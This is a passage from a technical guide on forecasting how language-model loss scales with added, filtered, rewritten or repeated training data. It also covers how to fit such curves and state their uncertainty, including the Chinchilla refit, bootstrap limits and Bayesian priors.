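All of these shapes describe a loss. A gain is the difference between two losses, and the difference between two power laws is usually not a power law. A simple model illustrates this, but it is an assumption about how sources work that no experiment has established.

Suppose the loss on the target test is E + B D^(-β), where D counts ordinary tokens, and the model has already seen T of them. Suppose also that one token from the new source is worth γ ordinary tokens. If the developer simply adds n source tokens to the training, the effective amount of data grows from T to T + γn, and the gain over the original model is

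G(n) = B T^(-β) [1 − (1 + γn/T)^(-β)]

For small n, the gain is close to βγB T^(-β-1) n, so doubling n doubles the gain, and the slope on a log-log plot is 1. For large n, the gain approaches B T^(-β), which is all the loss that more data could remove, and the slope falls to 0, so no single exponent describes the whole curve.

The loss is the shifted power law from the first table with d = T/γ, because (T + γn)^(-β) equals γ^(-β) (n + T/γ)^(-β). An unshifted power law in n suits a model trained from scratch on the source. For a model that has already been trained on a lot of other text, it is the wrong shape until γn is much larger than T.

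Annealing runs with a replay baseline give a different curve. If the source makes up 10% of the run, n source tokens come with 9n ordinary ones, while the baseline gets 10n ordinary tokens. The gain is then

G(n) = B (T + 10n)^(-β) − B (T + (9 + γ)n)^(-β)

The table gives both gains for γ = 20 and β = 0.28, as a percentage of B T^(-β).

| Source tokens as a fraction of T | Gain when simply added | Its log-log slope | Gain at a 10% share |
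|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 5% | 0.89 | 4% |
| 0.05 | 18% | 0.65 | 11% |
| 0.1 | 26% | 0.52 | 14% |
| 0.22 | 38% | 0.38 | 15% |
| 1 | 57% | 0.20 | 13% |
| 10 | 77% | 0.08 | 7% |

At a 10% share, the gain peaks near n = 0.22T and then shrinks, although both runs are still improving. The baseline catches up because it receives so much ordinary text that little loss remains for either run to remove. The source still helps at n = 10T, where its run has 2.9 times as many effective tokens as the baseline.

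In Ostapenko and colleagues' experiments, T was about 1.18 trillion tokens and the longest run used 7.55 billion source tokens, or 0.0064T. With γ = 20, the model's predicted gain is almost proportional to n over the whole series and peaks at about 250 billion source tokens. A straight line through the first and last points on a log-log plot would overestimate the gain from 100 billion tokens by a factor of 2.6, even without noise.

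These numbers assume that every token counts equally, regardless of the learning rate at that point in training, and that γ is constant. With a constant γ of this size, the gain could not flatten within the first few billion tokens, but the gain from rephrased medical text did. If the model is roughly right, rephrased tokens must have become less valuable as their number grew.

A straight line through the logarithms of the gains also can't show a source turning harmful. It corresponds to G = c n^s with a positive c, which never reaches zero, and a negative gain has no logarithm to plot. Ostapenko and colleagues nevertheless describe the eventual harm from rephrased text as effectively predictable from their smaller runs. They plot most results on log-log axes, which they say better reflect a power law, but in an appendix they write the gain as a + b log c, where c is now the compute spent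 on the source. With a negative b, this logarithmic law could cross zero and so predict harm, which the power law can't do.

The appendix divides a budget among several sources to maximize the sum of their gains. With logarithmic gains, the best share for source i is b_i divided by the sum of all the b's. The constant a_i drops out, so a source that performs badly at every affordable amount still receives money if its b is positive. This happens because the logarithm of zero is minus infinity, so the predicted gain from spending nothing on that source is also minus infinity.

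It is safer to fit the baseline losses and the source losses separately, then subtract one curve from the other, because the difference can then rise, peak or turn negative to match the runs. If the ordinary-data curve is well measured, the developer can also use it to find how many ordinary tokens would give the same loss as each source run, and solve for γ. A steady γ means the source's tokens remain equally useful, a falling γ suggests the source is becoming repetitive, and a γ below 1 means its tokens are less useful than ordinary text.

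### What a better source changes

If a source token is always worth γ ordinary tokens, a model trained only on the source has the loss E + Bγ^(-β) n^(-β). Only the coefficient changes, and the exponent β and the floor E stay the same. With γ = 20 and β = 0.28, the coefficient is 57% lower than B. The curves of two sources that differ only in γ never cross, so a single low-noise run on each would be enough to rank them. Ranking is harder if the sources also differ in exponent or floor.

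Ardalani, Kang and colleagues (2026) ran the largest test of this in *How Text Quality Interventions Reshape Neural Scaling Laws for LLMs*. They made 23 data sets from one web crawl, 14 by filtering and nine by having a language model rewrite some or all of the text. They trained over 2,000 models on them and fitted the two-variable law separately for each data set. The exponents varied as well as the coefficients, and many of the fitted curves crossed, so they concluded that the best data set depends on scale.

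The changes in B and β are hard to interpret separately, though. Across the data sets, the two had a rank correlation of 0.96 to 0.97. The algebra of the fit would produce such a correlation even without the tension that Ardalani and colleagues see, in which data that improves the exponent tends to worsen the coefficient. B is the loss above the floor after a single token, whereas even the shortest runs used 100 million. The runs fix the height of the curve at, say, 5 billion tokens, so raising β by 0.01 requires raising B by 25% to keep that height the same.

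B can be misleading, even in their own figures. Its fitted value for the original web text was 2.6 times that for text rewritten as questions and answers. But the original text also had a higher exponent (0.321 compared with 0.291), so at 10 billion tokens the loss that limited data added above the floor was only 33% higher. To avoid this problem, a developer can write the law as E + V (n/n₀)^(-β), with n₀ in the middle of the measured range, and compare sources by V.

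The floors cause more trouble. In an appendix, Ardalani and colleagues fitted the law to 299 combinations of training set and test text, with about 40 runs for each. In 59% of them the fitted floor was below 0.1, which is impossible for real text. A floor that is too low also makes the fitted exponent too low. In the filtering experiments, with runs of up to 40 billion tokens, most of the plotted floors were below 0.8, with exponents of 0.15 to 0.18. In the rewriting experiments, with runs of up to 200 billion tokens, the floors were about 1.4 to 1.5 and the exponents about 0.29 to 0.34, even for the unfiltered web text. The difference in run length probably explains much of the gap in exponents. One filtered set doesn't fit this explanation, because it had a high floor of 1.35 but an exponent of only 0.18.

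To check whether the differences between filters were real, they repeated the fits with a penalty that pulled each floor towards a theoretical value. Floors near zero became rare (3.3%), and the differences between filters remained. This is some evidence that the data changes the exponent. However, the theoretical value depends on the word frequencies in each training set, so the penalty could have introduced some of the differences.

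The ranking of datasets by β can also depend on the test text. When Ardalani and colleagues ranked the filtered sets by β on different test texts, the rankings had an average correlation of 0.32, compared with 0.91 for the rewritten sets. An exponent measured on general web text may therefore be a poor predictor of how a filtered source performs on medical questions.

Liu and Gore (2026), in *Neural Scaling Universality*, argue that the exponents hardly depend on the data. In their theory, the data exponent is 1/3 because of softmax, the function that turns a model's outputs into probabilities. When one next token is much more likely than the rest, softmax makes the gradients shrink as the model improves, and the loss falls in inverse proportion to the cube root of training time. Training time is roughly proportional to the number of tokens in a single pass through the data, so the same exponent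 applies to data. The details of the text would affect only the coefficient.

They point out that 1/3 lies between the data exponent that Hoffmann and colleagues published, 0.28, and the 0.37 that others found when they refitted the law. They also show that laws with the exponents fixed in advance fit three families of models well. But a good fit with a fixed exponent doesn't rule out other exponents, and they left out Hoffmann and colleagues' shortest runs, which did not follow the law. They call universality a hypothesis that needs more verification.

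The question matters in practice because a developer who knows the exponent has only two unknowns left to fit. In the example with six runs at 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 and 32 billion tokens, knowing the exponent reduces the forecast error at 256 billion from 2.6σ to 0.9σ, or from 0.021 to about 0.007. Assuming a wrong exponent adds a fixed error. If the developer assumes 1/3 and the true value is 0.3, the forecast is 0.012 too high, and the total error is still smaller than if the developer had fitted the exponent. If the true value is 0.2, the forecast is 0.043 too high, which is twice the error from fitting the exponent.

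A reasonable compromise is to fit several sources together with a shared exponent, then check whether separate exponents fit clearly better. A shared exponent makes the comparison more stable, but if the sources also share a floor, their fitted curves cannot cross.

### The value of single examples

A source is a collection of documents, and some of them may keep their value longer than others. Covert, Ji and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for the Value of Individual Data Points in Machine Learning*, measured how much a single training example z improves a model that already has k examples. On average, the improvement followed

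ψ_k(z) = c(z) / k^α(z)

with a separate coefficient and exponent for each example. If the whole data set follows a power law with a floor and exponent β, the average improvement from one more example is βB/k^(β+1), the marginal return from earlier. An α of 1.3 therefore corresponds to a β of 0.3. An α of exactly 1 corresponds to a logarithm, because the sum of 1/k grows like ln k.

One test used 1,000 film reviews and a simple classifier, with training sets of 100 to 1,000 examples. For each review, 1,000 measurements were averaged at each of ten training-set sizes, because a single measurement is so noisy that the same example can appear helpful in one training set and harmful in another. The exponents often lay between 1 and 1.5, and some examples made the model worse on average.

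The ranking of examples by value can therefore change with the amount of data. Suppose one example has c = 10 and α = 1.5, and another has c = 1 and α = 1. The first is worth more until the training set reaches 100 examples, after which the second is worth more. A source containing both kinds has no single exponent. Most of its early gains come from the examples with high exponents, but the examples with low exponents account for most of the later gains, so the curve falls more slowly at large n than the early runs suggest.

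This is one possible explanation for why curves cross and power laws bend. But Covert and colleagues tested logistic regression, support vector machines and small neural networks, and it is still an open question whether documents in a language model's training set behave the same way.

### Sources that run out

So far, n has been the number of new tokens. A purchased archive has a fixed size, and once the model has trained on all of it, the developer can only repeat it.

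Muennighoff, Rush and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models*, trained over 400 models with up to 9 billion parameters to measure what repeated text is worth. They assume that each pass through the data is worth a fixed fraction less than the one before. Adding up the passes gives a geometric series, which they approximate by

D′ = U + U R* (1 − e^(-R/R*))

U is the number of unique tokens, R the number of repetitions after the first pass, and D′ the number of new tokens that would be as useful as all the passes combined. Fitting 182 runs gave the constant R* ≈ 15.4, so D′ can't exceed 16.4U however often the developer repeats the text.

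For the web collection C4, their fitted loss from limited data is 1488/D^0.353, where D is the number of tokens. The table applies the formula to a source of 10 billion unique tokens.

| Passes | Tokens processed (billion) | Effective tokens D′ (billion) | Loss from limited data | The same with all-new text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 10 | 0.439 | 0.439 |
| 4 | 40 | 37 | 0.276 | 0.269 |
| 16 | 160 | 106 | 0.191 | 0.165 |
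| 40 | 400 | 152 | 0.168 | 0.119 |
| 100 | 1,000 | 164 | 0.164 | 0.086 |

Training on the same text four times is nearly as good as training once on four times as much text. An 8.7-billion-parameter model had a final loss 0.5% higher after four passes over 44 billion tokens than after one pass over 178 billion. The data term alone predicts a gap of about 0.2%. The full law also reduces the effective parameter count of a model that is too large for its unique data, which accounts for most of the remaining gap.

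TinyGSM, the set of maths problems that improved more slowly than its rewrite, has only 1.8 billion tokens. By the same formula, going through it four times should be worth 6.7 billion new tokens instead of 7.2 billion, so repetition would explain little of the slower improvement. But R* comes from models trained from scratch on varied web text, and narrow maths problems may lose their value faster when repeated.

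This equation can't describe harmful repetition, because D′ never falls. Muennighoff and colleagues saw the loss rise after too many passes, and they removed most such runs from the fit. They argue that a developer can stop training before that point, but this requires knowing where it is.

Lovelace, Belardi and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training*, add a term for overfitting, in which a model memorises its training text at the expense of patterns that hold for new text. Their simplest version is

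L = E + A N^(-α) + B (U(1 + R))^(-β) + P R N/U

Repeated tokens count in full in the third term, while the last term adds a penalty that grows with the number of repetitions and with the size of the model relative to its unique data. With this single extra constant P, the law fitted both their runs and the published runs of Muennighoff and colleagues better than the effective-data formula did. A version with four extra constants, in which each further repetition does more damage than the last, fitted better still.

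For a model of fixed size, the simple version has a best number of passes. Setting the derivative with respect to R to zero gives

(1 + R)^(1+β) = βB U^(1-β) / (P N)

With β = 0.35, a model ten times as large should make 5.5 times fewer passes, and a source ten times as large allows three times as many. A developer who finds the best number of passes for a small model and uses the same number for a large one will therefore overfit the large model.

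Lovelace and colleagues tested their four-constant law by training the configurations that different laws predicted would be best. For 500 million unique tokens and 2 × 10^19 FLOPs, the effective-data law predicted 950 million parameters and seven passes, which gave a loss of 2.96. The four-constant law predicted 2.2 billion parameters and three passes, which gave a loss of 2.88.

The penalty also depends on weight decay, which pulls the parameters towards zero at every step and makes memorising harder. Raising weight decay to ten times the usual strength reduced P by about 70%. If nothing else in the law changed, the formula above would then allow 2.4 times as many passes.

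Baron, Berman and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Data-Constrained Scaling with Hyperparameter Transfer and Ensembling*, found that with 100 million unique tokens, the four-constant law predicts that the best achievable loss falls until the budget reaches 10^18 to 10^19 FLOPs and then rises. They attribute this rise to the fixed training settings behind the law. In their experiments, the best weight decay grew with both the size of the model and the number of passes, by about 58% for each doubling of the passes. They also averaged the predictions of several separately trained models, which uses more compute without the same overfitting. The earlier recipe reached its lowest loss, 3.35, at 10^19 FLOPs. Their recipe reached 3.27 with the same compute and fell below 3.20 with ten times as much.

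A data-scaling curve measured on repeated text with a fixed weight decay may therefore turn upwards because the weight decay is too weak, even though the model could still learn more from the source. The developer should repeat the longest run with a stronger weight decay before concluding that the source is exhausted.

It is also unclear how to apply these laws to a source that makes up a tenth of an annealing run, because they assume that the model repeats its entire training set. If a model with 7 billion parameters trains on TinyGSM as part of a mix, N/U is 3.9 when U counts only TinyGSM, but about 0.006 when U includes the trillion or so ordinary tokens the model has already seen, so the predicted penalties differ by a factor of several hundred. The direct way to find out is to repeat a small sample of the source, at the planned share of the mix, as many times as the final run would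 repeat the whole source.

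## Fitting the curve and stating its uncertainty

A power law with a floor has three unknowns, so three runs are enough to solve for them by hand. The curve will match the runs perfectly, but a change of 0.01 in one measured loss can multiply the estimated amount of data needed to reach a target loss by 30.

### Three runs and three unknowns

Suppose a developer trains on 1, 4 and 16 billion tokens and measures losses of 2.40, 2.20 and 2.10. Under L(n) = E + B n^(-β), with n in billions of tokens, the two drops in loss are

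L(1) − L(4) = B (1 − 4^(-β)) = 0.20

L(4) − L(16) = B 4^(-β) (1 − 4^(-β)) = 0.10

Dividing the second by the first gives 4^(-β) = 0.5, so β = ln 2 / ln 4 = 0.5. Then B = 0.20 / (1 − 0.5) = 0.40, and E = 2.40 − 0.40 = 2.00. At 256 billion tokens, the curve gives a loss of 2.00 + 0.40/16 = 2.025. The extrapolation factor is 16, because 256 billion is 16 times the largest amount measured.

To find how much data a target loss T requires, the developer rearranges the equation:

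n = (B / (T − E))^(1/β)

For a target of 2.04, this is (0.40/0.04)², or 100 billion tokens. The table shows the same calculation with slightly different losses for the longest run.

| Loss at 16 billion | Ratio of drops | β | E | Data for a loss of 2.04 (billion tokens) | Loss at 256 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.09 | 0.55 | 0.43 | 1.956 | 47 | 1.996 |
| 2.10 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 2.000 | 100 | 2.025 |
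| 2.11 | 0.45 | 0.58 | 2.036 | about 3,000 | 2.051 |
| 2.12 | 0.40 | 0.66 | 2.067 | unreachable | 2.075 |

An error of 0.01 is only slightly larger than the standard deviation of 0.008 between seeds in the small models discussed earlier. Yet it changes the data requirement from 100 billion tokens to 47 billion or 3,000 billion, while the forecast loss at 256 billion tokens changes by less than 0.03 either way. The requirement is so unstable because the formula divides by T − E, which is 0.04 in the second row and less than 0.004 in the third. The curve is almost flat near the floor, so a small error in loss becomes a very large error in the number of tokens. Forecasting the loss for a given amount of data is therefore much safer than forecasting the amount of data needed for a given loss.

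An error of 0.01 at 4 billion tokens also moves the forecast, by about 0.02 in the opposite direction, and the same error at 1 billion moves it by 0.005. If all three losses have independent errors with standard deviation σ, the forecast has a standard deviation of about 3.6σ, or 0.029 for σ = 0.008. If the developer knew that the floor was 2.00, the forecast's standard deviation would fall to 0.4σ, so almost all the uncertainty comes from not knowing the floor.

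### Fitting more than three runs

With more runs than unknowns, no curve passes through every point, and the developer has to choose how to penalise the misses.

The simplest method is to fit a straight line to the logarithms of the losses and data amounts by ordinary regression. This assumes that the loss has a floor of zero. For the three runs above, it gives β = 0.05 and predicts a loss of 1.83 at 256 billion tokens, and that only 25 billion tokens are needed for a loss of 2.04. The line misses the middle run by 0.03, which is a clear sign of a poor fit at this noise level.

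Nonlinear least squares keeps the floor, E, in the model and fits E, B and β by minimizing the sum of squared errors. The developer can do this in a spreadsheet. For any fixed β, the loss is a linear function of n^(-β), with intercept E and slope B, so ordinary regression finds the best E and B. The developer repeats the regression for β from 0.05 to 1 in small steps and keeps the β that gives the smallest sum.

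Most published scaling laws follow Hoffmann and colleagues and use a different penalty, the Huber loss. It applies to the log residual z, which is the logarithm of the predicted loss minus the logarithm of the measured one. A z of 0.01 means that the prediction is about 1% too high. The penalty is

z²/2 if |z| ≤ δ, and δ(|z| − δ/2) otherwise

usually with δ = 0.001. A run with a residual of 0.01 counts 19 times as much as one with a residual of 0.001, whereas under least squares it would count 100 times as much. One failed run among hundreds therefore does little damage.

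With six runs, this advantage mostly disappears. Seed noise of 0.008 is 0.4% of a loss of 2, or four times δ, so nearly every run falls in the linear part of the penalty and the method nearly minimises absolute errors. With normally distributed noise and many runs, the estimates are then about 25% less precise than those from least squares. With few runs, the curve also tends to pass almost exactly through three of them, and the rest have little effect on it. Least squares is a better default for a short series, and if one run looks badly wrong, repeating it is better than relying on the penalty to reduce its influence.

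To minimise the Huber loss, developers use an optimizer such as L-BFGS, which starts from a guess at the parameters and adjusts them repeatedly to reduce the loss. It can stop at a local minimum that isn't the lowest, so Hoffmann and colleagues start it from a grid of 4,500 guesses and keep the best result.

### What went wrong in the Chinchilla fit

Even with that grid, the best-known fit of this kind was wrong. Hoffmann and colleagues used their scaling experiments to design Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model, and their law is often called the Chinchilla law. Besiroglu and colleagues recovered 245 of the runs from the position and colour of dots in a published figure, which gave each loss to within about 0.01. They left out five runs with very few tokens per parameter and refitted the law to the other 240.

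They found two mistakes. Hoffmann and colleagues had averaged the Huber loss over the runs instead of summing it. This made the value hundreds of times smaller, so the remaining improvements looked negligible and the optimizer stopped too early. Their paper also rounded the data exponent from 0.2849 to 0.28, which raises the predicted loss at 100 billion tokens by 0.04.

These mistakes change the estimated benefit of adding data. The next table shows how much the data term B D^(-β) lowers the loss when a developer goes from 100 billion to 1 trillion tokens at a fixed model size.

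| Version of the law | B | β | Fall in loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published, rounded | 410.7 | 0.28 | 0.162 |
| Published, unrounded | 410.7 | 0.2849 | 0.145 |
| Refitted | 2,085 | 0.3658 | 0.112 |

A buyer using the printed values would overestimate the improvement by 44%.

The early stopping also produced confidence intervals that were far too narrow. Hoffmann and colleagues reported an interval of 0.454 to 0.455 for the exponent that relates the best model size to compute. They estimated the interval by refitting the law to resampled runs, but each refit stopped close to where it started, so the results barely differed. Besiroglu and colleagues found a standard error of 0.018, which gives an 80% interval about 50 times as wide. Since errors shrink with the square root of the number of runs, an interval as narrow as the published one would have required about 600,000 runs.

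The advice to train on about 20 tokens per parameter still holds, because it also rested on two other methods. The refitted law agrees with it, while the published parameters imply about 70 tokens per parameter. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) also concludes that the guidance is robust. But that doesn't make the published law reliable for a buyer who needs it to calculate the effect of more data.

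Even the refitted B has a standard error of 1,293, or 62% of its value. Because errors in B and β largely offset each other within the measured range, an interval for the forecast is more useful than separate intervals for the parameters.

### Convenient approximations and a steadier solver

One of the methods that supported the 20-token advice avoids fitting the whole law. For each of several compute budgets, the developer trains models of different sizes, fits a parabola to their losses against the logarithm of model size, and takes its lowest point as the best size. *Problems with Chinchilla Approach 2* (Czech, Xu and colleagues, 2026) shows that this method can give the wrong answer even when the losses contain no noise, because the true curve is not a parabola.

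In one study, researchers fitted parabolas to exact losses calculated from the published Chinchilla law at budgets up to 10^21 FLOPs, then extrapolated to 10^24. The recommended number of tokens was 0.3% too low with a narrow range of model sizes and 5.1% too low with a wide one. The error reached 23% when one exponent in the law was three times the other, and badly centred model sizes could raise it to 35%.

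For Meta's Llama 3 runs, the parabolas give a token count about 60% higher than a direct fit of the law does. Czech and colleagues estimate that using the parabolas at the scale of the largest Llama 3 model would waste 6.5% of the training compute, or $1.4 million. The dollar figure seems to assume twice the H100's usual maximum speed for training. At the usual maximum, the waste would be about $2.8 million. Most of the error came from model sizes that were poorly centred or covered too little of the curve, and the two methods agreed closely once those runs were removed.

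A developer testing a single model size doesn't need parabolas, but fitting a straight line in logarithms has the same weakness. The error comes from the shape of the curve, so adding runs or reducing noise won't remove it.

Many developers prefer parabolas because a direct fit of the five-parameter law is numerically unstable. In one noise-free example, the fit was about 3.5 × 10^11 times more sensitive to some parameter changes than to others. The runs determined A and B poorly, as happens when every run has the same tokens-per-parameter ratio. Czech and colleagues propose a solver that searches only over the two exponents and calculates E, A and B by linear regression at each step. This reduced the sensitivity ratio to about 11, and the solver recovered the true parameters almost exactly. The spreadsheet method described above uses the same idea with one exponent.

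The shortcut works for squared errors in the loss but not for the Huber loss on log residuals, which some researchers prefer because they find it extrapolates better. For losses between 2.0 and 2.4, choosing between plain and logarithmic errors matters little because it changes the relative weight of the runs by at most 44%.

### Curves that fit almost equally well

A better solver finds the best fit more reliably, but other fits may be nearly as good. In the three-run example, the developer can fix β at a value other than 0.5 and find the best E and B for that value.

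| β | E | Largest miss on the three runs | Loss at 256 billion | Data for a loss of 2.04 (billion tokens) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 1.86 | 0.013 | 1.96 | 37 |
| 0.50 | 2.00 | 0 | 2.03 | 100 |
| 0.70 | 2.06 | 0.011 | 2.07 | unreachable |

With seed noise of 0.008, misses of 0.013 are unremarkable, so the runs don't rule out any of these curves.

Mlodozeniec and Frei (2026), in *Ambiguous Fits*, developed a way to find the full range of forecasts from such near-optimal fits. In an artificial example, they fitted a power law with a floor to ten losses between 10^17 and 10^21 FLOPs, each with 2% random noise. Two fits had penalties within 1% of the lowest possible. At 300 times the largest measured compute, their estimates of the compute needed to reach the same loss differed by a factor of 74.6. An ordinary fitting program would return one of these fits without indicating that the other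 existed.

Trying more starting points can't guarantee that every such fit turns up, so Mlodozeniec and Frei use branch and bound, a method that rules out whole ranges of parameters at once. For a single variable, they rewrite the law as

L(n) = E + C r^s

where C is the loss above the floor at the smallest data amount, s is the logarithm of n divided by that amount, and r = e^(-β). Raising E, C or r can never lower the prediction at a measured run. For any box of parameter values, the lowest values together therefore give the lowest possible prediction, and the highest values give the highest.

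In the three-run example, counting s in fourfold steps makes r equal to 4^(-β). Suppose a box contains all curves with E between 1.90 and 1.95, C between 0.40 and 0.45, and r between 0.3 and 0.4. At 16 billion tokens, their lowest possible prediction is 1.90 + 0.40 × 0.3² = 1.936, and their highest is 1.95 + 0.45 × 0.4² = 2.022. The measured loss is 2.10, so every curve in the box misses by at least 0.078. The algorithm can discard the box without testing any individual curve. If it can't rule a box out, it cuts the box in half and checks each half.

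To find the highest forecast, the algorithm first checks the boxes that allow the highest prediction at the target scale. It stops when it reaches a box whose curves all fit well enough. A similar search finds the lowest forecast. Each search took at most 45 seconds for the artificial example.

Mlodozeniec and Frei also examined four published sets of runs: Chinchilla, Llama 3, an Apple series and an open series called Delphi. They used between 81 and 149 runs from each set. They fitted the five-parameter law in the standard way from 3,125 starting points, then searched for other fits that were at least as good. They compared the forecasts from these fits at 300 times the largest compute. The forecasts of the compute needed to reach a target loss differed by a factor of 14 to 146, depending on the set of runs.

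Part of this spread comes from poor optimization. The standard fits had penalties 2% to 180% above the minimum, so the comparison included some mediocre curves. For Llama 3, a grid of 32 starting points found a better fit than the grid of 3,125. The standard fit in these tests also averages the Huber loss and keeps the optimizer's default stopping rule, so it may have stopped early for the same reason as the original Chinchilla fit. However, a full branch-and-bound search required too much computation for five parameters at this precision. Mlodozeniec and Frei instead used a local search, which can miss extreme curves, so the true spreads could be wider but not narrower.

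Neither kind of range is a probability interval. A 1% tolerance has no statistical meaning, and the method treats the measured losses as exact. In the three-run example, the best fit has a penalty of zero, so no other curve has a penalty within 1% of it. The range would have no width, even though an error of 0.01 in one run can change the data requirement by a factor of 30.

The range also assumes that the equation is right. In the artificial example, the forecasts from near-optimal fits of the equation run from 0.120 to 0.239 at 300 times the measured compute. But the formula that generated the data has no floor, and its exponent changes partway through the measured range. The true loss at that scale is about 0.045, less than half the lowest forecast.

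### Using the noise between runs

A developer who knows the noise can replace the arbitrary tolerance with one based on it. Let S be the sum of squared misses for a curve. The developer keeps every curve with

S ≤ S_min + 4σ²

and reports the highest and lowest forecasts among them. If the equation is right and the noise is normal, this gives roughly a 95% interval for one forecast. For the three-run example with σ = 0.008, the loss at 256 billion tokens is between 1.96 and 2.07. The exponent can be anywhere from 0.30 to 0.73, and the floor from 1.85 to 2.07. The data needed for a loss of 2.04 ranges from about 34 billion tokens to an infinite amount.

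The interval depends on σ, which is hard to estimate from a few runs. Two seeds give only one difference, so a 95% interval based on it must extend 12.7 standard errors in each direction, compared with about 2 when σ is known. With five seeds, the multiplier falls to 2.8. If σ is estimated from the residuals of six runs fitted with a three-parameter curve, it is 3.2. For the earlier series of six doublings, whose forecast had a standard error of 0.021, the 95% interval is ±0.04 if σ is known but ±0.07 if the developer estimates the same σ from the residuals. A good estimate of σ from similar models can therefore be more useful than an extra seed.

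A forecast also becomes less certain the further it extends beyond the measured runs. *Foundations of the Scaling Law* (2026) points out that an error in the exponent adds uncertainty in proportion to the logarithm of that distance. An error of 0.05 in β changes the predicted loss above the floor by about 14% when the curve is extended by a factor of 16, and by about 28% when it is extended by a factor of 256.

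### Resampling the runs

The bootstrap is a way to estimate uncertainty from the runs themselves. It draws as many runs as there are in the data set, with replacement, so some appear more than once and others not at all. It then refits the curve to this sample, and repeats both steps thousands of times. The spread of the forecasts indicates the uncertainty. Besiroglu and colleagues used 4,000 resamples of their 240 runs, a data set large enough that losing any one run makes little difference.

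With five runs, the method doesn't give a reliable measure of error. About 10% of resamples contain fewer than three different data amounts, too few to determine the curve. Another 48% contain exactly three, so the curve usually passes through all of them and their noise carries over into the forecast. A third of the resamples leave out the longest run, which matters most. The resulting spread also depends heavily on how the program handles failed or extreme fits.

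Bootstrapping works even worse with three runs, because every resample that contains all three gives the same curve. *Deriving Neural Scaling Laws from the statistics of natural language* (2026) calls a three-point bootstrap "essentially degenerate" even for a straight line with two unknowns, and uses four points instead.

A residual bootstrap keeps all the data amounts. It adds the observed misses back to the fitted curve in random order and fits again. *M3* (2026) applied this to 20 runs of a model of financial market data and obtained a 95% interval of 0.19 to 0.46 for a data exponent of 0.31. Under the fitted law, doubling the data could therefore remove 13% to 27% of the loss due to limited data. The paper cautions that the interval omits variation between repeated runs, because the study has only one run per configuration. Such variation contributes to the misses, but it can't be separated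 from errors in the equation without repeated runs.

*On the origin of neural scaling laws* (2026) uses a variant that leaves each miss at its own data amount and randomly flips its sign. Five runs allow only 32 combinations of signs. With so few runs, the misses in any residual bootstrap are also too small, because the fitted curve partly follows the noise. With five runs and three unknowns, they are typically only 63% as large as the true errors. With three runs they are all zero, so the estimated uncertainty would be zero too.

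The developer can avoid these problems by refitting the curve a few thousand times, each time adding random errors with a known σ to the fitted losses, and recording the forecasts. This works with any number of runs, but like the other methods it assumes that the equation is right.

In *Practical Scaling Laws*, Bryant and Liu (2026) fitted the Chinchilla law to networks that classify handwritten digits and forecast the loss of the runs with the most compute. The error was about a third of the loss. Across 200 bootstrap refits, it ranged only from 0.328 to 0.334 on a logarithmic scale. The refits agreed because they all used the same unsuitable equation.

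An alternative is conformal prediction, which sets the width of an interval from past forecast errors. A standard 90% interval requires at least nine runs that were not used in the fit. The coverage guarantee also assumes that the new run resembles those runs, which is doubtful if the new run is much larger.

### Learning from earlier curves

When there are few runs, evidence from earlier data sources can narrow the forecast. Bayesian methods start with a prior, a distribution of curves considered plausible before the new runs, and then give more weight to the curves that match the new losses.

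The three-run example shows how strongly a prior can affect the fit. Alone, the runs give an exponent of 0.50 with a standard error of 0.11. Suppose a prior based on earlier sources has a mean of 0.33 and a standard deviation of 0.05. Weighting each estimate by the inverse of its variance gives a combined exponent of 0.36, with 82% of the weight on the prior. The forecast loss at 256 billion tokens falls from 2.025 to 1.98, and the data needed for a loss of 2.04 falls from 100 billion tokens to 45 billion. If the new source has an unusual exponent, the prior makes the forecast worse.

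Researchers usually calculate such results by Markov chain Monte Carlo (MCMC), which samples possible parameters, drawing those that fit well more often. In *Efficient Bayesian Learning Curve Extrapolation using Prior-Data Fitted Networks*, Adriaensen, Müller and colleagues (2023) replaced MCMC with a neural network called LC-PFN. They generated artificial curves by combining three basic shapes with noise, and trained the network to predict the rest of each curve from its beginning. Given the start of a new curve, LC-PFN outputs a probability distribution for each later point. It was more than 10,000 times faster than MCMC and could give better distributions, though speed matters little when fitting one curve.

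LC-PFN's prior describes scores during a single training run, and it can fail on other kinds of curve. *Bayesian Neural Scaling Law Extrapolation with Prior-Data Fitted Networks* introduces a similar network, NSL-PFN, whose artificial curves resemble scaling laws and sometimes contain breaks or rising sections. On a group of language-model curves, the typical error was about 12% for LC-PFN and 0.13% for NSL-PFN, but a power law with a floor did slightly better, at 0.10%. NSL-PFN did better than the power law on irregular curves. Averaged over four groups of language tasks, its error was 1.9%, compared with 3.7% for the power law.

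Lin, Ament and colleagues (2026), in *Empirical Gaussian Processes*, take the prior directly from past curves, without choosing an equation. They calculate the average past curve and how strongly its values at different points vary together. Suppose that with earlier sources the loss fell by 0.12 on average between 4 and 16 billion tokens, with a standard deviation of 0.04, and by 0.08 between 16 and 256 billion, with a standard deviation of 0.03. If the two falls had a correlation of 0.8, a new source with a first fall of 0.10 has an expected second fall of

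0.08 + 0.8 × (0.03/0.04) × (0.10 − 0.12) = 0.068

with a standard deviation of 0.018. Applied to the three-run example, this gives a loss of about 2.03 at 256 billion tokens.

Lin and colleagues tested the method on networks trained for 50 passes over 35 data sets. It predicted the later part of training better than power laws or LC-PFN did, especially when given only a small part of the curve. Accuracy improved steadily with the number of past curves, and they acknowledge that the method works poorly with few. It therefore suits a laboratory that has already tested many sources at the same model size. A company testing its first source has no past curves of its own, and published curves from other models may be a poor substitute.

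### Comparing several shapes

All of these intervals assume that the chosen equation is correct, unless the developer includes alternatives. The next table shows four of the shapes from the previous section fitted to the same three runs.

| Shape | Largest miss | Loss at 256 billion |
|---|---|---|
| Logarithm | 0.033 | 1.78 |
| Pure power law | 0.030 | 1.83 |
| Power law with a floor | 0 | 2.03 |
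| Exponential | 0 | 2.10 |

The logarithm and the pure power law miss the runs by enough to be rejected. But the exponential passes through all three runs as exactly as the power law with a floor does. It predicts no further improvement after 16 billion tokens, and its forecast lies outside the interval of 1.96 to 2.07. Experience with other language models favours the power law, so the exponential deserves less weight, but the three runs are no evidence against it.

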